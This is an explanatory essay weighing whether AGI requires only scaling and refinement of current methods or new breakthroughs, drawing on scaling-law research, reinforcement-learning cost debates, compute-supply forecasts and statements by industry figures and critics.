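# Is AGI a Matter of Execution or of New Breakthroughs?

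## What is claimed when people say only execution remains?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about what today's systems still need to reach it. Some think the field already has every fundamental idea it needs and that only execution remains, meaning larger computers, more and better data, and steady improvement of existing methods. Others think at least one fundamental idea is missing, such as a way for a system to keep learning after its training has ended.

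The disagreement here is about how AGI will be reached, which people often confuse with the disagreement about when. Someone could think current methods suffice and still expect the remaining work to take thirty years, or think a breakthrough is necessary and expect it within a year.

### How current systems work

Most leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs): neural networks that their makers first train to predict the next token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network is usually a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation by the name of attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network computes three new vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the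 query of token i with the key of each available token j and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens available to token i. Token i receives the values of those tokens, each multiplied by its weight. In "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", most of the weight for the token "it" can go to "glass", so "it" receives what the network has computed about the glass. After the last layer, the network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

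The computation attention requires grows faster than the length of the text. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, the blogger Philipp Dubach explains that 4 tokens require 16 comparisons and 8 tokens require 64, so doubling the text quadruples the work. The transformer, which uses attention, still displaced its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM worked through a text one token at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. Dubach credits the transformer's success to this fit with the hardware more than to any theoretical beauty in attention.

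Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives enormous amounts of text and predicts each token from those before it. Its error on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to reduce the average error slightly. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

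The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a math problem or a piece of software, a checker compares each result with the known answer or runs the tests, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. A model trained this way to work through intermediate steps before answering is called a reasoning model. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

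In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explains the point of these intermediate steps. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but almost all of them need a scratch pad. A model fresh from pre-training has only its immediate intuition. The text it learned from rarely shows the intermediate steps, because people publish their conclusions but not most of their thinking. So the model had to find useful chains of thought for itself. Producing each chain takes computation when the model is used, called inference compute, which gave developers something to increase besides the size of the training run.

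### What would count as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could fail at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. OpenAI has also used other wording. VentureBeat (2025) cites its description of AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

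Some surveys of AI researchers have used a much stricter standard, under which machines must do every task, including physical work, better than people can. Machines that outperformed people at everything except, say, rewiring old houses would not meet it.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from experts and from people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI but sets a high bar for other work. A commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that could do all the work at twenty times the cost of human labour would not count, so an improvement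 in efficiency alone could be enough to make it AGI.

Definitions of AGI cannot be ranked simply from lenient to strict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition used in a well-known forecast on the prediction site Metaculus on these grounds. The definition includes a robotics requirement that may be harder to meet than doing remote office jobs, but it does not require the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights.

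A definition of AGI can also be so lenient that nothing is left to argue about. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asks Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, how far off an AI system is that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replies. "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman meant the definition to be fairly demanding, but Huang then points out that he said a billion and did not say forever. Huang suggests that an agent might build a small web app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each, and that the business might fold shortly afterwards. He puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent. If building one briefly successful app counts as AGI, the question of whether current methods suffice is trivial, and answering it doesn't show whether those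 methods could produce a system able to run Nvidia, which is closer to AGI as described by OpenAI's charter or the Forecasting Research Institute.

R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers himself "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expects it within a couple of years and thinks it will be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many things and still weak at some basic ones, but with a minimum level high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The percentage is hard to interpret. It fits the execution view if the last 20 or 30% is more of the same work. But if the last part is one ability that more of the same work can't produce, a system could stay at 80% indefinitely.

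### Four kinds of change

Much of the dispute comes from people drawing the line between "execution" and "breakthrough" in different places, so it helps to separate four kinds of change.

- Scaling is the use of more compute, data or parameters with the method unchanged. McGrew describes the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 chiefly in these terms, as an increase in pre-training.
- Refinement improves a known method without changing its principle. In a "mixture of experts", for example, the network sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Dubach discusses, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token.
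- A new method is a principle of training or memory that was not in use before, added to networks that still learn by gradient descent. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own chains of thought was one when it arrived.
- A new framework replaces the transformer, or replaces next-token prediction, as the core of the system. Diffusion language models are a candidate. Dubach's example is LLaDA, which produces a text by removing noise from the whole of it at once instead of adding one token after another.

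Execution consists of scaling and refinement. A breakthrough is a new method or framework without which AGI could not be achieved.

The claim that scaling alone suffices is much stronger than the claim that scaling and refinement suffice, and it poorly describes what people on the execution side believe. McGrew himself says that pre-training has reached diminishing returns. Evidence against pure scaling therefore does not refute the more moderate claim. In an October 2025 lecture summarised by R&D World, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, cited two of that year's models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as disappointments. If he was right about both, that would be a reason to doubt that scale alone is enough, but it would be little evidence about whether scale is enough when combined with better data, more efficient attention and longer reasoning. Opinion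 surveys require the same care, including the one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which asked about "scaling up" current approaches.

People also infer "transformers cannot get there" from "LLMs cannot get there", which does not follow. A transformer is a kind of network, and engineers can train it on video, robot movements or the outcomes of actions. Someone who thinks predicting text is the wrong way to learn about the world may therefore have no objection to transformers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has called LLMs a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, but that verdict does not by itself rule out a transformer with a different training objective. LLaDA generates text by removing noise instead of predicting the next token, and the network that does this can still be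 a transformer. A language model also need not be a transformer.

Brockman defends the LLM version of the claim. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go is over: "it is going to go to AGI." The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* contrasts this with the view that real understanding requires multimodal world models, which learn how situations change from images and video. Brockman's position is riskier than the claim that transformers suffice, because it could be wrong even if that claim is right.

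Some systems are hard to classify as either refined transformers or new frameworks. Jamba, a model from the company AI21, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, which process long sequences with less computation. Jamba still predicts the next token and learns by gradient descent, and the change is meant to save computation, so "refinement" seems to me the better label for it and for similar cases. But a defender of the execution view who calls every successful new design a refinement has made no prediction that could turn out wrong.

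### McGrew's argument

McGrew gives the fullest statement of the execution view. He expects people looking back from 2030 or 2035 to name three fundamental concepts behind AI progress: language models built on transformers, the scaling of their pre-training, and reasoning. When his hosts at Sequoia Capital ask whether there are any others, he says there are none. Multimodality, which means handling images, sound and computer screens along with text, is part of all three.

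McGrew's evidence is his memory of 2020, when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 but not yet released it. He says the roadmap was already fairly obvious to the people there. They would increase pre-training to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and add modalities until a model could operate a computer. They were also starting to experiment with extra computation when a model answers, which they developed into reasoning from 2021. The computer-use project began before a group of staff left to found Anthropic. One of its two members went to Anthropic and the other stayed at OpenAI, and years later both companies released products that grew out of the idea. McGrew infers that the ideas came early and the following years were spent making them work.

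His view does not commit him to an early date for AGI, because he thinks the remaining development and refinement is "extremely hard". His example is the use of tools, such as a search engine, in the middle of a chain of thought. Everyone training o1 knew they wanted this, but it still took about six months to reach users, in o3. He says the next steps in reasoning will be less obvious, and progress will slow as the easy gains run out. Pre-training is slower still, because a model's intelligence rises only with the logarithm of the compute used to train it, and each new step has to wait for a new data centre.

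The interview's title is bolder than McGrew's argument. He says that the three concepts will explain "more and more intelligence", and that this may be AGI or may be something different. He also predicts that no new fundamental idea will have emerged by 2035, and says he thinks he is right but "kind of" hopes he is wrong. That prediction could come true even if there were still no AGI.

McGrew's testimony is useful because he was there, and few people outside OpenAI could know what its researchers expected in 2020. But he is recalling a plan after seeing which parts of it succeeded, and people tend to forget the parts that failed. Reasoning also complicates his case. He calls it a "missing piece", and OpenAI developed it after GPT-3, so by his own account, anyone who had said in 2020 that transformers and pre-training were enough would have left out something necessary. He can reply that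 the experiments had already begun. But that makes the forecast for 2035 harder to check, because early experiments on the next missing piece may be under way now, and only insiders would know.

### Altman's two statements

Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME presented the sentence alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is the natural reading of "traditionally". Altman gave no technical argument in the post and did not say whether OpenAI had a complete method or a research programme he expected to succeed.

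Marcus answered the next day in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, listing difficulties for which he sees no principled solution: unreliability on problems unlike those in training, shaky common sense, and invented facts. He reports that o1's performance on competition mathematics fell 30% after small changes such as new variable names. His examples come from models of 2024 and earlier, so they cannot show how later models perform. He also says he is not completely certain that AGI is out of sight.

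Then, in early 2026, Altman told students, probably at Stanford's TreeHacks hackathon on 14 February, that he would bet that there is another architecture to find, "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". The remark spread in March. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took it as a retreat from the January 2025 claim and a sign that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

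Altman said that a better architecture exists, but in his headline Marcus attributes to him the claim that AGI needs one. A better architecture could exist without being necessary for AGI, just as jets were better than propeller aircraft but weren't needed to cross the Atlantic. The rest of Altman's talk suggests that he doesn't think AGI needs a new architecture. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told the audience that today's second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. At another Stanford appearance, reported by The Decoder, he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided".

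However, a better architecture can become a necessary one when resources are limited. Much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM came from using the available hardware well. Suppose the next architecture offers a similar gain and reaches a given ability with a hundredth of the compute. If there are enough chips, power and data to reach AGI with the old design, the new one saves money and time. If any of these runs out first, AGI needs the new design in practice, even though the old one would have worked with unlimited resources. So whether Altman's architecture would be a breakthrough in the strict sense depends partly on how much compute the world can supply.

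Marcus has a better case on two other points. A gain as large as the transformer's would be new and fundamental by any ordinary standard, so if Altman wins his bet before 2035, McGrew's forecast is wrong, whether or not AGI needed the discovery. Altman also made a more damaging admission than the one Marcus seized on, saying in the appearance The Decoder reports that LLMs "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgment. AGI must be able to do such tasks well, though Altman did not say that this would take a new idea.

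### The four premises

The execution view is that scaling and refining present methods is enough for AGI, in some demanding sense of the term. The case for it draws on four premises.

1. Returns to scale continue. More compute must go on buying more ability, and the supply must last. On McGrew's logarithmic relation, if one step up takes ten times the compute, three steps take a thousand times. Altman told the students at TreeHacks that the early results felt like the discovery of a new law of physics. Marcus replies, in the lecture that R&D World summarises, that scaling laws are empirical regularities like Moore's law, which ran out.

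2. Past progress needed few new ideas. This is the premise that McGrew's memories of 2020 support. The execution view could survive without it, because the field might have needed a dozen ideas and already have the last of them. But a history full of indispensable surprises would make it hard to believe that the surprises stopped in 2025.

3. Transformers face no barrier in principle. There must be no kind of thinking essential to AGI that a transformer cannot carry out, whatever its size and training, even with a scratch pad and tools. A barrier that affects only a bare network answering in one step would not be enough to refute this.

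4. The remaining gaps yield to refinement. Nobody on either side denies that there are gaps. The premise is that reliability on unfamiliar problems, judgment over long tasks and learning on the job will improve through better data, longer context and more training of the known kinds. It could be false even if the other three were true: a transformer might be able in principle to do everything a person does, and the known ways of training it might still never get it there.

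## What does more computing power buy, and how long can its supply grow?

The first premise of the execution view is that scaling up models will keep improving them. This premise rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and to the amount of data and compute used to train it.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss, meaning the average error on the next token, fell along a power law, so multiplying the parameters or the compute by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided that data and compute were plentiful. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. The network's shape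 hardly mattered, and its ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

They also worked out how best to use more compute. With ten times as much, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

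The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each step of gradient descent moves the parameters. It normally shrinks over a training run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which distorted the comparison between long and short ones. To test their rule, Hoffmann's team used the same compute budget as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

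Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because the data is finite. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

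Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its size penalty is about 0.083 and its data penalty about 0.163, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times as much compute could split the increase evenly by multiplying both N and D by √10, or about 3.2. The penalties would then fall to about 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss to about 1.86. The geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens would rise from about 14.4% to 15.5%.

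Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, disputed the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and the published formula fitted these points badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too far, and they later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. Margins of error as narrow as those they reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The table compares the two fits for Chinchilla and for larger budgets, again with an even split.

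| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The corrected fit supports the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla actually had, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. The correction also raised the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82, which puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.16 above the floor instead of about 0.25. In both fits, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one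 before.

### Why the loss doesn't say which abilities appear

The fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 doesn't by itself show whether the improvement is trivial or momentous, even though so much compute went into it. Loss is averaged over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict or are unpredictable for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A model that learned to complete proofs correctly might improve on only a tiny fraction of its tokens.

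Chinchilla, for example, had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared them, including one of mathematics problems. But on the MMLU questions in college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher scored 37%. With four options per question, both scores are close to guessing, so the difference may be noise. Either way, the lower loss did not bring any visible ability in college mathematics.

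Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly, which may be partly due to how they are scored. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and earns a point only if every step is right. If a model's reliability per step rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from about 1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a leap even though each step improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that apparent leaps come from metrics of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice exams by replacing right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, such as the probability that the model gave the correct option. The jump remained, and performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold.

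A scaling law can predict when a model will reach a given loss, but if thresholds like this are common, someone still has to find out what loss a given ability requires. Attempts to predict test scores directly have a poor record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that loss tracks capability well, even across different architectures, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. But developers keep changing the data, because better data is one of their main ways of improving a model.

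### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

The two newer ways to spend compute, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference, don't follow Hoffmann's formula.

The largest public study of RL scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on it. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

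R(C) = R_start + (R_max − R_start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R(C) is the success rate after using compute C, R_start is the rate before RL, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, it takes 9 times C_mid to reach 90% of the possible gain and 99 times C_mid to reach 99%.

The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 processor-hours, and results from the second half were close to the forecast. But their best recipe for a model with 8 billion parameters had a fitted ceiling of 61%, and more compute would not push that recipe much beyond it.

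Some changes raised the ceiling, though. Doing the arithmetic in the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised one ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Other popular adjustments mostly helped a model approach the same ceiling faster. This favours the version of the execution view that includes refinement, since the final recipe combined existing techniques and introduced no new principle. It counts against the expectation that RL will keep producing gains with the method and model unchanged.

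RL's gains also spread unevenly to other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. After RL, models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given 1,024 attempts, which suggests training made them favour some strategies and neglect others that occasionally worked.

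There were exceptions. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never find these strategies, and Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in how often a model uses each of its existing strategies is enough to explain results in both directions. So RL on one kind of problem can help with others, but not yet reliably.

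### Ord's cost argument and the replies

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL is about to become too expensive to scale. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a competition mathematics test, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On the charts' logarithmic scales, RL's slope is about half that of inference, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord therefore estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000 times to match what 100 times the inference achieves. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with four tenfold increases in RL raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

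Ord says RL is inefficient because the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether the result was right, whereas in pre-training every token of text provides a correct answer to learn from. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

At first, scaling up RL added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and every tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. xAI suggested that RL compute had matched pre-training compute for its Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that achieving a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through RL alone would now require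 a millionfold increase in compute. For xAI, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 processors in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity to train the model.

That would leave inference as the main way to turn compute into ability, and Ord sees two problems with it. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord also thinks longer thinking gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent. He did allow that a further tenfold increase in RL could produce one more jump beyond GPT-5.

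Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL improves models largely by letting them make use of longer outputs, but disputes how long the cost will last. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

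Epoch also thinks the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can change those slopes. In Khatri's experiments, results improved more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with a common older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

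Epoch's price trend is convincing evidence that abilities become cheap after someone has achieved them, but it doesn't show that the next ability will arrive. The falling price matters a great deal for definitions of AGI that include a limit on cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given test score had fallen very fast, yet much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models.

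The bills are also rising partly because models can now do bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates a model that thinks longer about the same task from one that takes on a bigger task, which would also take a person more hours. It estimates that, on tasks long enough that frontier models succeed only half the time, the models cost about 3% of what human labour would, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If so, cost is not yet what stops AI from doing more of people's work. Ord's worry about training remains, because cheap inference does not make the next tenfold increase in RL any cheaper.

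### Amodei's few inputs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and draws a broader conclusion from results like these than most people do. He argued in a 2017 memo on what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, and again in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that clever techniques matter much less than researchers like to think. In his view, a few general inputs explain most progress: the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement as scale grows. The rest is mostly engineering to keep the training of a very large network stable. On this view, RL continues the approach of pre-training, because it is another objective to which developers can apply large amounts of compute.

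The 2020 paper supports Amodei on architecture, at least within the transformer family, where large changes in shape barely affected the loss. Khatri's results are more mixed. A seemingly minor numerical detail changed the limit of a model's performance, which fits his point about stability. But the choice of the formula that RL optimises also changed that limit, and that choice is closer to a technique.

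The weak point in Amodei's list is the objective. The step from next-token prediction to RL was a new method, and the list allows for more such steps, but it gives no basis for predicting when the next will come or whether AGI needs one. If learning on the job turned out to need a different objective, Amodei could say the hypothesis had held and his critics could still say they had been right about the missing breakthrough.

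### How long the supply can grow

According to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these have allowed the compute used in the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year. More efficient algorithms raise the combined effect to about tenfold a year, by the report's cautious estimate.

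Most of the growth in hardware therefore comes from spending, which can't keep growing at this rate for long. Spending that grows 2.5 times a year increases almost a hundredfold in five years, so an industry that began by spending 1% of the world's economic output would end up spending nearly all of it. When spending stops growing, falling chip prices will still increase compute, but only by 1.5 times a year. A tenfold increase would then take nearly six years, compared with about 20 months at fourfold annual growth.

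The supply of text is another limit. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer who quadruples compute every year should also double the training text every year. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 292 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times what Chinchilla had. A developer who started from Chinchilla's compute budget in 2022 and quadrupled it each year could train such a model around 2029. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Some sources had already run short by 2022, when Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia more than three times.

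Developers can respond by having models generate their own data, for example by training the next model on the current one's correct solutions to checkable problems. Genewein and colleagues think training on a model's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. This is plausible for mathematics and software, where solutions are easy to check and new problems are nearly unlimited. It's less clear for work such as managing people or judging a business plan, where it may take years to see whether a decision was right, and people may still disagree. Training on checkable problems may not be enough for such work, because Cheng found in experiments that the skills learned this way carry over only sometimes.

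Chips and their memory limit inference as well as training. A transformer keeps the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in fast memory as it works, so an agent with a long history uses a lot of that memory. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Demand may be even larger. Epoch AI thinks a compute shortage is probably near if present trends continue, especially for agents with long histories. It expects access to the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to soon match today's frontier.

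Electricity matters for the same reason, since every additional chip needs power to run. Developers now plan data centres in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Genewein's team think the investment in power and data centres suggests that growth could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade. Effective compute would then be about a thousand times what it is today. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

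### Has progress slowed?

If returns were already collapsing, broad measures of ability should show it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is. Models can then be compared even if they were given different tests, and the scale can continue after the older tests become too easy. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's own trend for the best models since September 2024 is about 14 points a year.

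Measured progress hasn't slowed, and another year of data now counts against the view that the disappointments of 2025 were the start of a plateau. Ord's argument is still consistent with the data, because he expected one more jump before the difficulty began. The next few years will test his argument better than the past year did.

Between GPT-5 and Astra, developers increased compute but also changed their data, algorithms and software, so the gains on the index don't measure the returns to compute alone. The index's points also have no fixed meaning outside it. Steady growth in points has depended on inputs that grow exponentially, so it would probably slow if spending levelled off, even if each tenfold increase in compute still added as many points as before.

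### From continued gains to AGI

If the index rose another 15 points a year until 2030, whether that amounted to AGI would depend on what the tests leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for example, covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could rise on the index through large gains on mathematics, programming and science questions, yet still be unable to learn the habits of a particular office over six months. The score would not reflect that weakness if no test in the index measured it.

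The case for expecting such abilities to improve anyway rests on pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model got better at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, it got better at predicting other kinds by about the same amount. The execution view depends on this sort of general improvement. But the finding was about predicting text, and it came from the stage of training whose returns McGrew says are diminishing and whose supply of human data is running out. RL, which developers now rely on for much of the improvement in models, has produced less uniform gains so far. If that continues, developers will have to build training problems for each ability they want. For an ability such as learning on the job, they would first have to work out what problems to set and how to check the results.

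## How much of past progress came from new ideas?

The second premise of the execution view is that past progress needed few new ideas. McGrew's memories of 2020 support it. Researchers have also tried to measure how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better use of it.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If reaching a certain test score takes 900 units of compute one year, 300 the next and 100 the year after, efficiency is tripling every year. A developer who also quadruples training compute each year multiplies effective compute by 4 × 3 = 12 each year. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. In this example, compute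 accounts for log 4 / log 12, or about 56%, of the growth.

The efficiency factor is hard to measure because almost nobody trains old designs at today's scale for comparison. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) infers it from the published results of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, which researchers had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and newspapers. Ho's team took Hoffmann's scaling formula, let the effective number of parameters and training tokens grow exponentially with a model's publication date, and found the growth rates that best fitted the models' errors. These rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency rose a little less than threefold a year. From 2014 to 2023, efficiency grew about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold.

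Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scale behind Epoch's Capabilities Index instead of prediction error, and a simpler formula:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute improves a model, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the team compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation share a recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and matching each year's rise with compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The slope differed between generations, so the estimate was 4 times a year with Llama 2's slope and 20 with Llama 3.1's. A smaller slope gives a higher estimate because, if extra compute improves models less, better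 algorithms and data must explain more of the progress.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls by tracking the smallest amount that had reached each level of a widely used benchmark index. This amount fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level and about 60 in his weighted average, although the factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to roughly 30,000.

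| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Prediction error, pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6 times | 1 to 50 | Benchmark ability of the best models |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |
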